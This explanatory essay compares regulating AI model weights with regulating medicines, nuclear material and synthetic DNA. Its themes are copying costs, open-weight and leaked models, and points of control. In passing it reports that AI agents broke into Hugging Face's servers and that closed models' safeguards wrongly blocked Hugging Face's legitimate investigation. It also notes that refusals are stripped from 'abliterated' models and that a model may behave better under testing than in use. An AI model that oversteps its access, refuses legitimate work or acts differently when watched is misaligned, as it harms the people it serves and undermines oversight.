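# Why AI models are harder to regulate than medicines: copying, distribution and leaked model weights

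## What an AI model is as a file and what it costs to copy

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer file, which makes it harder to regulate than a medicine. Whoever holds the file can copy it, send it anywhere and run it without its maker's help, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. Governments regulate medicines largely by controlling the places they pass through. Inspectors can examine a drug or hold it back at the factory, the border, the warehouse or the pharmacy. Nuclear material moves through a similar chain of plants and reactors. Proposals for regulating AI often borrow from these systems, and in 2026 the White House took up the idea of reviewing AI models like drugs.

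Regulators can still act on AI models, because many people use them over the internet, on the developer's computers. The developer then has much more control over the model than a drug company has over pills a patient has taken home. How much regulators can do therefore depends largely on what the file contains and who has it.

### What training produces

A language model such as Claude turns a question into an answer by putting the text through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*, or parameters. Before training, the weights are essentially random and the output is gibberish. Training software takes a passage from a huge collection of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of words or fragments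 of words.

Training an AI model produces a long list of fixed numbers called weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in a 2024 report on published weights that these numbers determine what the model produces for a given input. RAND, a research organisation that has studied how to protect weights from theft, describes them as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Somebody who has the weights, ordinary software and enough suitable chips can run the model without having the training data or repeating the training.

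Training is the expensive part. Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) reports that training a model with 65 billion parameters takes about 21 days on 2,048 specialised chips, or roughly a million chip-hours. Further training of a finished model, known as *fine-tuning*, costs far less and can still change the model's behaviour substantially.

### Who can watch, change or stop a model's use

A *hosted model* stays on its provider's computers. Customers send requests over a network and receive only the answers. The provider can log the requests, close accounts, add filters and replace the model with a corrected version for everyone at once. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Anthropic's disclosure that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported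 the accounts and used its findings to strengthen its *safeguards*, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the software used for training. After release, the developer can't see who is using the model or for what, and can't withdraw access. A platform may delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights can go on sharing them by other routes, according to NTIA.

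Anyone with a copy of a model can also change it. Some safeguards try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading versions of them. CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", slang for a model whose refusals somebody has removed. One of the two organisations behind the framework that Tse and colleagues published, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models itself, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate how much control a developer gives up by releasing them.

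A *leaked model* is one whose weights have reached people the owner did not authorise, through theft or because a legitimate recipient passed them on, as happened with LLaMA in 2023. They can then do everything that holders of an open-weight model can do. A leak may be worse than a release in one respect, because the developer of a hosted model may have relied on filters that run on its own servers and are not part of the weights. A developer that plans to publish knows that such filters won't protect anybody after release, and can keep hazardous material out of the training data instead.

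A host's control is still incomplete. Users trick hosted models into answering forbidden requests, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can sometimes override safeguards through the fine-tuning services that providers sell. A host's control also hinders legitimate users. When AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified some of Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it. CBS News reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead.

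There are arrangements in between, such as giving vetted researchers access first and publishing the weights later. A developer can release the weights of a hosted model at any time, but can't take them back once people have downloaded them.

### Rival and excludable goods

Economists call a good *rival* if one person's use of it prevents another person's use, and *non-rival* if any number of people can use it without interfering with each other. A good is *excludable* if its owner can keep others from using it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, stresses that rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on law. His example is computer code, which an owner can make excludable with a law against copying or with encryption.

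Pills and AI chips are both rival and excludable. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), two people can't use the same processing capacity at the same moment, and an owner who notices an intruder on the system can easily remove the intruder. Model weights are non-rival wherever they are stored. If an intruder copies them, the owner still has them, and the intruder keeps the copy even after losing access to the system.

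Whether weights are excludable depends on who holds them. A hosted model is excludable because the provider decides who gets an account. Once the weights are public or have leaked, the owner has no technical means of keeping anyone out and can rely only on the law. The law can still restrain large companies, which are easy to find and have money to lose. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, lets anyone use, copy, modify and distribute the weights, but a hosting business with more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months must first sign a separate agreement. Such terms are harder to enforce against private individuals. On Hugging Face, someone other than Meta uploaded the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with a note telling visitors to use it only if they had already obtained access by filling out a form. The page showed 1,972 downloads in a month, and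 there is no way to tell from the note how many of those people had filled out the form.

Romer's argument depends on copying a design costing a trivial amount compared with creating it, which is easy to check for weights. He accepts that non-rivalry is an idealisation, so the argument holds even though every file sits on some physical disk.

### How long a copy takes

If a model has *N* parameters, each stored in *b* bits, and the connection carries *r* bits per second, then sending the file takes

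$$t = \frac{N \times b}{r}$$

seconds. Take the 65-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. The file is 130 gigabytes (GB). At 1 gigabit per second, a fast connection but one that some households have, it takes 1,040 seconds, or a little over 17 minutes. Training the same model took three weeks.

Kimi K3 is far larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters at a nominal 4 bits each. The formula gives a size of 1.4 terabytes (TB, each 1,000 GB) and a transfer time of about 3.1 hours. The actual download is somewhat larger. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put it at 1.56 TB when Moonshot released the weights in July, and a third party's copy of the repository on Hugging Face has the same total, spread over 118 files. The 4-bit format stores a shared scaling factor with each small block of weights, and some parts of the model are probably stored at higher precision, which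 would account for the difference. At 1.56 TB, the transfer takes about three and a half hours. The weights would fit on a pocket-sized portable drive, but users posting on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page put the cost of the hardware needed to run the model at anywhere from $100,000 to over $1 million.

So far this is one copy. Suppose that one person has the 130 GB file and that in each round every holder passes on one complete copy to somebody new. The number of holders doubles each time:

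$$\text{holders after } n \text{ rounds} = 2^n$$

After ten rounds there are 1,024 copies, counting the original. At 1,040 seconds each, the ten rounds take 2 hours and 53 minutes. They would take about 35 hours for Kimi K3 at its published size.

The estimate is generous in some ways, because it assumes that everyone has a free gigabit connection in both directions, finds a willing recipient at once, and never loses interest. On a connection a tenth as fast, ten rounds of the smaller file take more than a day. Demand may also be limited. GitHub, a platform for sharing software, told NTIA that even for material posted publicly "the default state is obscurity", and that how widely a model spreads depends on whether people discover it. That seems right, so the figure of 1,024 describes what the technology permits and doesn't predict what will happen to any particular file.

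In other ways the assumptions are too strict. A platform like Hugging Face can serve many people at once rather than in rounds. BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users, splits a file into pieces so people can pass on the pieces they have while they wait for the rest. NTIA records that the French company Mistral AI deliberately published its Mixtral 8x7b model this way.

Preventing the first unauthorised copy is worth much more than tracking down later ones, because erased copies can be replaced quickly. If the authorities found and erased half of the 1,024 copies, and the remaining 512 holders carried on as before, there would be 1,024 again after one round of copying, about 17 minutes later.

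### Points of control, and five questions

Nearly all the milk in a typical supermarket has come through a dairy. A health inspector can keep a bad batch off the shelves by stopping the lorries there, without visiting every farm and kitchen. She can also use the dairy's records to find out which shops to call about milk that has already left. The dairy is a *point of control*, a place, firm or material that a product must pass through and where a regulator can inspect or stop it. *Infrastructure-based control* is regulation that works through physical points of control, such as factories, ports, pharmacies or data centres.

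Regulators can oversee a hosted model through its provider and data centre, much as they can oversee milk through a dairy, but a file on a thousand private disks has no such central point. Many things fall somewhere between the two, and five questions help to place them. The same questions apply to a drug, a kilogram of uranium, an encryption program or a model.

1. *Can a holder copy the thing cheaply?* The comparison to make is between the cost of the second copy and the cost of the first. If a second one needs another factory, the regulator can watch the factories.

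2. *Does each use consume material?* A patient who has swallowed a pill needs another one, so cutting off the supply eventually ends the use. Running a model takes electricity and time on a chip, but the weights are the same after a billion answers as they were after the first.

3. *Can its movement be detected?* Crates take up space and radioactive material gives off radiation. A large download looks much like any other large download. Developers can try to put a hidden signal into a model's output (a watermark) or into the weights themselves (a fingerprint), so that investigators can trace a modified copy to its source. Tse and colleagues report that both are harder to sustain once the weights are public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists tools for tracing harmful models as something researchers need to develop.

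4. *Can it be recalled or repaired?* A recall works when the seller knows where the goods went and the buyers have a reason to send them back. A host can repair a flaw for all its users by changing one system. With published weights, the developer can offer a better version, and each person who built something on the old one decides whether to switch. Somebody who wants the flaw, because it lets the model answer dangerous questions, will keep the old file.

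5. *Is there an identifiable party to sanction?* Fines and licences only work on someone the regulator can name. The original developer is usually easy to name, but the person who misuses a copy may be a stranger to the developer in another country. Size makes a difference here. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal demand to take a model down has an addressee. A small model on a private laptop may never come to a regulator's attention at all.

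## How drug approval controls a physical product

People who want governments to license AI models often take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their example. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a new medicine, and the company has to supply the evidence. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this *approval regulation*. The regulator requires a firm to test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Some laws only require testing or only restrict who can enter a market. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the two powers strengthen each other, because a company will test more, and in the way the regulator prescribes, if it can't sell the product until the regulator is satisfied.

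### How the FDA got its veto

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials inspect medicines already on sale and remove them. Companies could sell a new medicine without getting permission or checking whether it was poisonous. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes the case that changed this. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, and dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a toxic antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

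The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to recover the drug. They tracked down the company's 200 salesmen and went through thousands of order slips, and one inspector found a bottle on a dead man's grave. They recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. The FDA could seize the drug only because it was misbranded, since the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to act.

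The authorities could recover 97.5 percent of the product because the people who held the medicine couldn't copy it. If the authorities erased the same share of the 1,024 model files in the earlier example, the 25 or so remaining holders could replace the lost copies in under two hours.

The following year, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused a much larger disaster in Europe, Congress also required proof that a drug works.

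### Following Ozempic from the clinic to the pharmacy

Ozempic is a weekly injection for type 2 diabetes from the Danish company Novo Nordisk. Its active ingredient is semaglutide. Before testing such a drug on people, a company has to show the FDA its results in animals and its plan for the human trials. It also needs the approval of an institutional review board, a panel of scientists and laypeople that oversees research at a hospital or similar institution. Control at this stage happens at the clinic, since a company can hardly give a new drug to hundreds of patients without doctors knowing.

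The trials normally have three phases. In Phase 1, 20 to 80 people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find its most frequent side effects and see how the body breaks it down. In Phase 2, researchers test it on a few dozen to about 300 patients for early evidence of whether it works, often with a comparison group on a placebo. Phase 3 involves several hundred to about 3,000 people and covers different populations and doses, and combinations with other drugs. The trial sites are again the point of control, because they keep their own medical records, which FDA inspectors can compare with the data that the company received. According to FDA figures from about 2007, the agency carried out 300 to 400 of these inspections a year and found numerous or serious problems, such as falsified data, in about 3 percent of them.

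Novo Nordisk applied for approval of Ozempic on December 5, 2016. At this stage the FDA controls the drug through the company, which can't market it without approval. The agency has 60 days to turn away an incomplete application and aims to decide most standard ones within ten months. Chon's *Cross-Discipline Team Leader Review* lists more than two dozen people who worked on Ozempic, including statisticians, an eye specialist and two reviewers for the manufacturing facilities. After 30 weeks, the drug had lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points more than a placebo. A two-year trial found no excess risk to the heart, but it found more complications of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that better blood sugar control should help prevent. The FDA held a public meeting with outside experts, and Chon concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks,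 partly because doctors can monitor and treat the eye disease. The FDA doesn't regard any drug as absolutely safe, and uses "safe" to mean that the benefits appear to outweigh the known risks.

The FDA also inspects the factory before it approves a drug. A company may make a small batch for its trials, then lose a supplier or run into quality problems when it scales up, so it has to show that the product it will sell is the same as the one it tested. The FDA reviews the label too, which gives it a say in what doctors and patients read about the drug. The label for Ozempic (Novo Nordisk, 2017) warns of a risk of thyroid tumours and gives telephone numbers for reporting suspected side effects to the company or the FDA.

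Once a drug is on sale, doctors and pharmacies control access to it. Patients can't lawfully get Ozempic, for example, without a prescription. Doctors can also decline to prescribe a drug they think doesn't help, and insurers can decline to pay for it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes both as an important second line of defence when the regulator hasn't been rigorous enough. Wholesalers and pharmacists can use lot and serial numbers to trace a suspect package. When the FDA (2025) investigated one counterfeit batch, it already had six adverse-event reports for that lot number and concluded that all six concerned the genuine product.

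The FDA can keep regulating a drug through the company for as long as the company sells it. In a 2026 letter, more than eight years after approving Ozempic, the FDA reminded Novo Nordisk of its duty to report safety problems. The FDA can also order further studies. Its 2017 approval letter required one in patients aged 10 to 17, to be completed in December 2026, and a later letter required annual reports on a redesigned version. If a drug turns out to be dangerous, the FDA can have the label changed or take the product off the market, relying on distributors and pharmacies to send back their stock. But the AI Now Institute found that the agency has much less power, and a much weaker record of using it successfully, once a product is on sale.

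### What AI would need to have in common with medicine

According to Carpenter and Ezell, this kind of regulation works only if the regulator can identify the product and the firm responsible for it, has tests that can measure the risks, and can detect when testing and development are taking place. It also helps if the industry is small enough to watch and if other institutions, such as the medical profession, help to enforce the rules.

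In medicine the product is a molecule, so researchers can pool data from thousands of patients who all took the same substance. An AI model is harder to define because fine-tuning or new surrounding software can change its behaviour after approval. The regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product, and whether an accident with one version is evidence about the others.

AI firms are easier to identify, at least those that develop *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time. But other companies may deploy those models and add their own safeguards, often without the expertise or inside information to test the result properly. Regulation also makes an industry easier for outsiders to understand over time. Drug companies have departments for dealing with regulators because the law requires them to file paperwork. Carpenter and Ezell point out that outsiders know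 less about the structure of the AI industry partly because governments haven't regulated it.

AI and medicine differ most in how well their risks can be measured. The reviewers of Ozempic knew to look for heart disease, inflammation of the pancreas and thyroid cancer. In the two-year trial, they had 254 first major cardiovascular events to compare between groups. Doctors knew how to diagnose and count even the unexpected eye problem. Blood sugar, the main measure of benefit, was a stand-in for outcomes such as blindness and kidney disease, which large trials in the 1990s had linked to it. AI developers have many tests, but none whose scores have a comparable link to the chance of a catastrophe.

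The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 about situations in which people can list the possible events but can't say how likely they are. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that with AI, nobody can even list all the possible events. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls this the central limitation of current risk analysis. "Red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, helps only with scenarios that somebody has thought of. Financial regulators had the same problem before 2008, when they tested institutions against imaginary crises but didn't imagine a bad enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than it does in use. For reasons like these, the AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style checks suit particular applications of AI better than general-purpose models.

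*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes filling the gap with an AI version of a US Treasury exercise on terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware hits a large cloud provider. An AI version seems worth trying, especially since the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. But it would estimate only the damage if a particular disaster happened, whereas a drug reviewer also knows roughly how often the harm occurs.

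Drug testing is also easier to observe than AI testing. The FDA learns of a trial before it begins, and hospitals and outside scientists take part. AI developers can test in private and have commercial reasons not to share the results. A regulator might have access to the laboratory but see only some of the tests, or see the original model but not a modified version. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and they found nothing similar for frontier AI in 2024.

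It is hard to sell a new medicine in secret, because insurance pays only if the provider is recognised and the drug is on the insurer's list. Training a frontier model is also hard to hide, since it takes a large data centre whose operator could notice and report it. A small laboratory, or one in a country with looser rules, might escape notice.

Carpenter and Ezell tentatively suggest that approval regulation may depend on having only a few large firms. The high cost of training frontier models tends to keep the number of AI firms small, while more efficient training methods make it easier for others to enter. Common international rules would also matter much more for AI than for drugs, because harm from a model could spread so easily across borders. The history of medicine offers some encouragement. European drug regulators used to be less strict than the FDA, but they tightened their rules,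 and the FDA did not loosen its own to compete.

### A failed drug on the shelf and an unreleased model

A veto over sales protects the public only if products kept off the market are harmless, which is mostly true of medicines. Drug companies abandon many compounds during testing, and Carpenter and Ezell see little risk that anyone will take those compounds and use them for something else. An unreleased AI model can be dangerous while its developer is still deciding what to do with it. Someone might steal the weights or develop a similar model, and little besides cybersecurity and intellectual property law prevents this. Carpenter and Ezell note that in most regulated markets, intellectual property law deals with people who take a product for profit, not those who want to misuse it.

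A regulator might need to step in before any release of an AI model. It could require approval for a large training run, for certain later modifications, or for operating a data centre where a developer trains and stores such models. A drug company also needs the FDA's permission before it tests a drug on people, but that requirement protects the volunteers. The company can usually make a compound and keep it in the laboratory without endangering anyone outside.

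The argument that AI models are harder to regulate than medicines is stronger for stolen models than for independently developed ones. A rival developing a similar model still needs chips, data and skilled staff, much as a rival drug company with a published formula still needs a factory, but a thief with the weights can skip all the development work.

Still, Carpenter and Ezell see enforceability and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk, rather than theft, as the two greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI. By enforceability they mean making developers test rigorously and preventing them from developing or deploying models without permission. The lack of indicators may be the more important obstacle.

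 A model that nobody could steal would still be hard to approve, because the regulator wouldn't know which test results ought to disqualify it.

Carpenter and Ezell say their argument is not an "impossibility result". AI may come to meet the conditions as tests improve and the industry stabilizes, and drug regulation took most of a century to develop. They acknowledge that learning by experience has a drawback, since the worst harms may be hard to recover from.

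### Drug recipes are information too

Medicines are harder to control than the comparison so far suggests. Much of the work of developing a new drug produces information, and a good deal of that information is public. Chon's review prints the chemical structure of semaglutide and lists the three changes that distinguish it from a natural hormone. The formula, like model weights, is non-rival in Romer's terms.

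When the patents on a drug run out, other companies can lawfully use its formula to sell generics, which contain the same active ingredient. Illegal laboratories also use drug formulas, for example to make fentanyl, a painkiller that hospitals also use, without seeking FDA approval.

Counterfeiters have got fake Ozempic into the legitimate US supply chain. The FDA reported in December 2023 that it had seized thousands of units. It seized several hundred more in April 2025, six days after Novo Nordisk reported them, and dozens more late that year. These figures count only what officials caught, so they don't show how many fakes reached patients or whether the problem is shrinking. Because a lot number is information, counterfeiters can copy it as easily as anything else on the packaging. The most recent fakes carried a genuine one, and the FDA had to tell people to check where on the label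 it appeared.

The contents are harder to copy. The public version of Chon's review leaves out how Novo Nordisk manufactures semaglutide, so an imitator has to work that out. The imitator also has to obtain the ingredients and keep the product sterile. A buyer can't tell by looking whether a fake pen contains semaglutide, something else or nothing useful. Software can check in minutes whether a copy of a model is identical to the original, if the developer or another trustworthy source has published a checksum, a short code calculated from the file.

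The biggest difference between medicines and models is that someone has to make and deliver every dose of a medicine, and each dose can be used only once. Each pen in Novo Nordisk's 2016 application held about 2 milligrams of semaglutide, enough for two weeks at the higher dose of 1 milligram a week. An illegal supplier with 1,000 customers on that dose would need to deliver 26,000 pens a year. A customs officer or pharmacist might notice any of them, and if the police closed the workshop, the customers would run out within weeks. Someone who wants to give 1,000 people a model needs to obtain the weights only once, and those people would keep their copies even if the source were shut down.

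The difference between medicines and AI models is smaller for some drugs than for others. Fentanyl is so potent that smugglers can hide many doses in a small parcel, which is one reason its supply is so hard to control. Generics are much easier to control, because a company that wants to sell them openly needs the FDA's approval and a factory that inspectors can visit.

### What the FDA fails to follow up

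Even though the FDA regulates known companies and a physical product, it doesn't ensure that every follow-up study is completed. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Moore and Furberg of the drugs the agency approved in 2008. Companies had made 85 commitments to carry out further studies after approval. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 (31 percent) and submitted 8 for FDA review.

Some of the remaining studies may have had long deadlines, like the Ozempic study in young patients, which isn't due to finish until nine years after the approval. But the figures fit the AI Now Institute's finding that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale. A company waiting for approval has a strong reason to finish its studies. Afterwards, its main reason is to keep the regulator's goodwill for its next drug. An AI regulator would have to rely on the same motive, and it would have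 no power over a stranger who had downloaded the weights.

### The five questions for medicines

1. *Can a holder copy the thing cheaply?* A patient can't turn one pen into two. A manufacturer can copy the drug for far less than it cost to develop, but needs equipment and ingredients for every batch.

2. *Does each use consume material?* Yes, and a patient on Ozempic needs a new dose every week. This gives regulators repeated opportunities to intervene, even if they missed the first shipment.

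3. *Can its movement be detected?* Usually, as long as it stays within the legal supply chain. Counterfeits show that lot numbers and licensed pharmacies don't catch everything, and small parcels of a potent drug are much harder to find.

4. *Can it be recalled or repaired?* Officials can recover unused stock if the sales records are good enough, and they can change the label for future patients. They can't recover a dose that somebody has already taken.

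5. *Is there an identifiable party to sanction?* For an approved drug there is a named company with a factory and future products to protect. For a counterfeit or an illegally made drug, investigators may have to find out who made it first.

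## Control of physical inputs in nuclear material, made-to-order DNA and AI chips

Drug regulators can tolerate published formulas because somebody still has to make every dose. Governments rely on the same need for physical production to control some things far more dangerous than drugs. They have little hope of keeping a bomb design or a virus's genetic sequence secret for good, so they watch the materials a person would need to use it. These are plutonium or enriched uranium for nuclear weapons and made-to-order DNA for engineered viruses. Since 2022, the United States has treated advanced chips as the equivalent for AI.

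Controlling physical inputs works when the information is useless without the input and the input is hard to get. Both conditions are true of nuclear weapons and of training a frontier model, but much less true of running a model that somebody else has already trained.

### How inspectors account for uranium and plutonium

Mined uranium can't be used in a bomb until a country processes it and *enriches* it, which means raising the share of one isotope, uranium-235. The other route is plutonium, which comes from irradiating uranium in a reactor and then reprocessing the spent fuel, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains. Both routes need large plants that are expensive to build and hard to hide.

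The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, inspects such plants in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its basic method resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. The operator of each plant records the nuclear material that comes in and goes out. From time to time the operator also measures everything on the site, and inspectors check the records and take measurements of their own. They then compare what should be there with what is there:

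$$\text{material unaccounted for} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments}) - \text{closing stock}$$

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the operator finds 519 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly off, or somebody may have taken it.

The IAEA judges how much missing material matters using the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency's table, in a copy kept by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sets this at 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. For natural uranium it is 10 tonnes,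 because the material needs much more work before anyone could use it in a weapon.

These figures allow for losses during manufacturing, so they are not estimates of how much a finished bomb contains. Some critics think they are still much too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the agency should divide the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight. The missing kilogram in the example would then be a full significant quantity.

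Small measurement errors are also a problem at large plants. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as scales, since a container with an intact seal probably still holds what it held at the last inspection.

The IAEA's authority has gaps. It doesn't track military material, which is left to the governments that own it, according to *Weapon-Grade Plutonium and Uranium, Tracking*. It also has no legal power over how a country guards its material against thieves. Its stocktaking covers only what a country declares. Libya imported uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment plants, in 1985, 2000 and 2001 without telling the IAEA. The agency began investigating in December 2003, after Libya itself announced it was giving up a secret weapons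 programme.

### Two failures to keep bomb designs secret

Governments have had much less success controlling nuclear information. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. The US government asked a federal court to block publication. The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same facts in public sources.

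In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) granted the government an injunction, which as far as he knew was the first of its kind in American history. He found that some of the article's concepts were not public, and that it had taken skill to find the public ones and put them together. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected by a later court, whereas wrongly letting it publish might help to bring about a nuclear war.

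The injunction achieved little because it restrained only one magazine, while other people had the same information and could print it first. Newspapers published the secret, the government abandoned the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

Warren had already explained why the leak might matter less than it seemed. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, since it takes a large, sophisticated industry and a team of talented scientists. He worried that the article might save a medium-sized country some time by letting it skip delays. As an example, he cited French physicists in the late 1930s whose equation for a nuclear reaction didn't fully account for neutrons setting off further rounds of fission. The mistake now seems elementary, but no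 physicist noticed it for about a year.

The second case involved digital files. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer in Pakistan's nuclear programme, ran a smuggling network that sold equipment and designs to other countries. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized computer files from three of his associates, a father and two sons named Tinner. Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, reports that the encrypted files came to over 1,000 megabytes and included warhead designs that were more compact and sophisticated than the one Khan had sold to Libya. On the gigabit connection from the earlier examples, 1,000 megabytes takes 8 seconds to send.

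The authorities had sealed Libya's blueprints and moved them to Washington. The Swiss government destroyed the Tinners' files, but it couldn't know whether other copies remained. Albright thought it unlikely that the Tinners had stored the designs only on the computers that held those files. A senior IAEA official asked him how anyone could recover the designs without knowing who had them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reported that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form, and called this a matter of serious concern.

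Up to this point the Khan case closely resembles a leak of model weights, but it differs in what the recipients could do next. Libya received documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon in late 2001 or early 2002, but the IAEA concluded that it couldn't design or manufacture the components. Libya also struggled to enrich uranium. Khan first offered to sell it centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, in 1984, but a Libyan official turned him down because the technology was too demanding. Libya later began buying from the network and got a single centrifuge to work in 2000. It then ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type. Large numbers of parts arrived, but the rotating ones never did. By the end of 2003 Libya had enriched none of the 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate it had imported.

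Physical controls had failed too, since the network obtained its equipment from companies and individuals in 13 countries. But even with this equipment, Libya still had years of difficult engineering to do. Other buyers may have been more competent, and North Korea did build nuclear weapons, partly with the help of illegal networks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years and gives the controls some of the credit. That seems fair, though it's hard to separate the effect of the controls from the difficulty of making a bomb.

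### Screening orders for DNA

In the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists filed a brief suggesting that recombinant DNA, then a young technology, might one day raise the same conflict between secrecy and public debate. Biologists have since published the genetic sequences of many viruses and bacteria. Researchers use these sequences to develop vaccines and follow outbreaks, and many people have copies, so withdrawing the dangerous sequences now would do a lot of harm to science and probably do little to hinder a determined attacker.

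A sequence is only text, however. Using it in a laboratory requires the actual DNA, which most laboratories order from specialised companies. In *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the US Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the health department, gives the open availability of sequence data as one of its reasons for concern about such orders. The companies are a natural point of control because they can check, before shipping, whether an order matches a sequence of concern and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

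American companies have mostly screened DNA orders voluntarily. The government published its first guidance in 2010, which the industry turned into its own standards, and issued a revised version in 2023. In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) went further with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, written under President Biden's executive order on AI. Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed the framework. According to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the same condition applied to benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

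In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to revise or replace that framework, and in September 2026 ASPR still said it would update its website once a new version was available. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) calls the path forward uncertain. The UK's 2024 guidance is also voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law.

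Even a restored American framework would not reach buyers without federal grants, because it works as a condition on those grants. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) asks Congress to support screening beyond federally funded research and to give agencies clearer authority over DNA synthesis, including benchtop machines. In June 2026 a group of biologists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in an *Open Letter* (2026) that GEN published.

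AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that mandatory screening would help careful companies compete with less careful foreign ones, although some companies might object that it would put them at a disadvantage. If the law applied to everyone who sells made-to-order DNA in the United States, companies that refused to screen would lose access to the world's largest market, and careful companies would stop losing business to them. This would work only if the law covered foreign sellers and were enforced. Benchtop machines may be a harder problem in the long run, because they move production from a few companies to many laboratories. The regulator would then have to work through the makers of the machines.

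So the United States has a physical point of control for made-to-order DNA, and a fairly broad group of people want to use it. But no settled rule requires companies to inspect anything there, which limits its value.

### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, along with people who know how to combine them. *Computing Power* argues that of these, compute is by far the easiest for a government to regulate. The paper rates the technical inputs, and the trained model that results, on four properties:

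| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Can its owner exclude others? | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Can a regulator measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Do only a few firms supply it? | High | Low | Medium | High |

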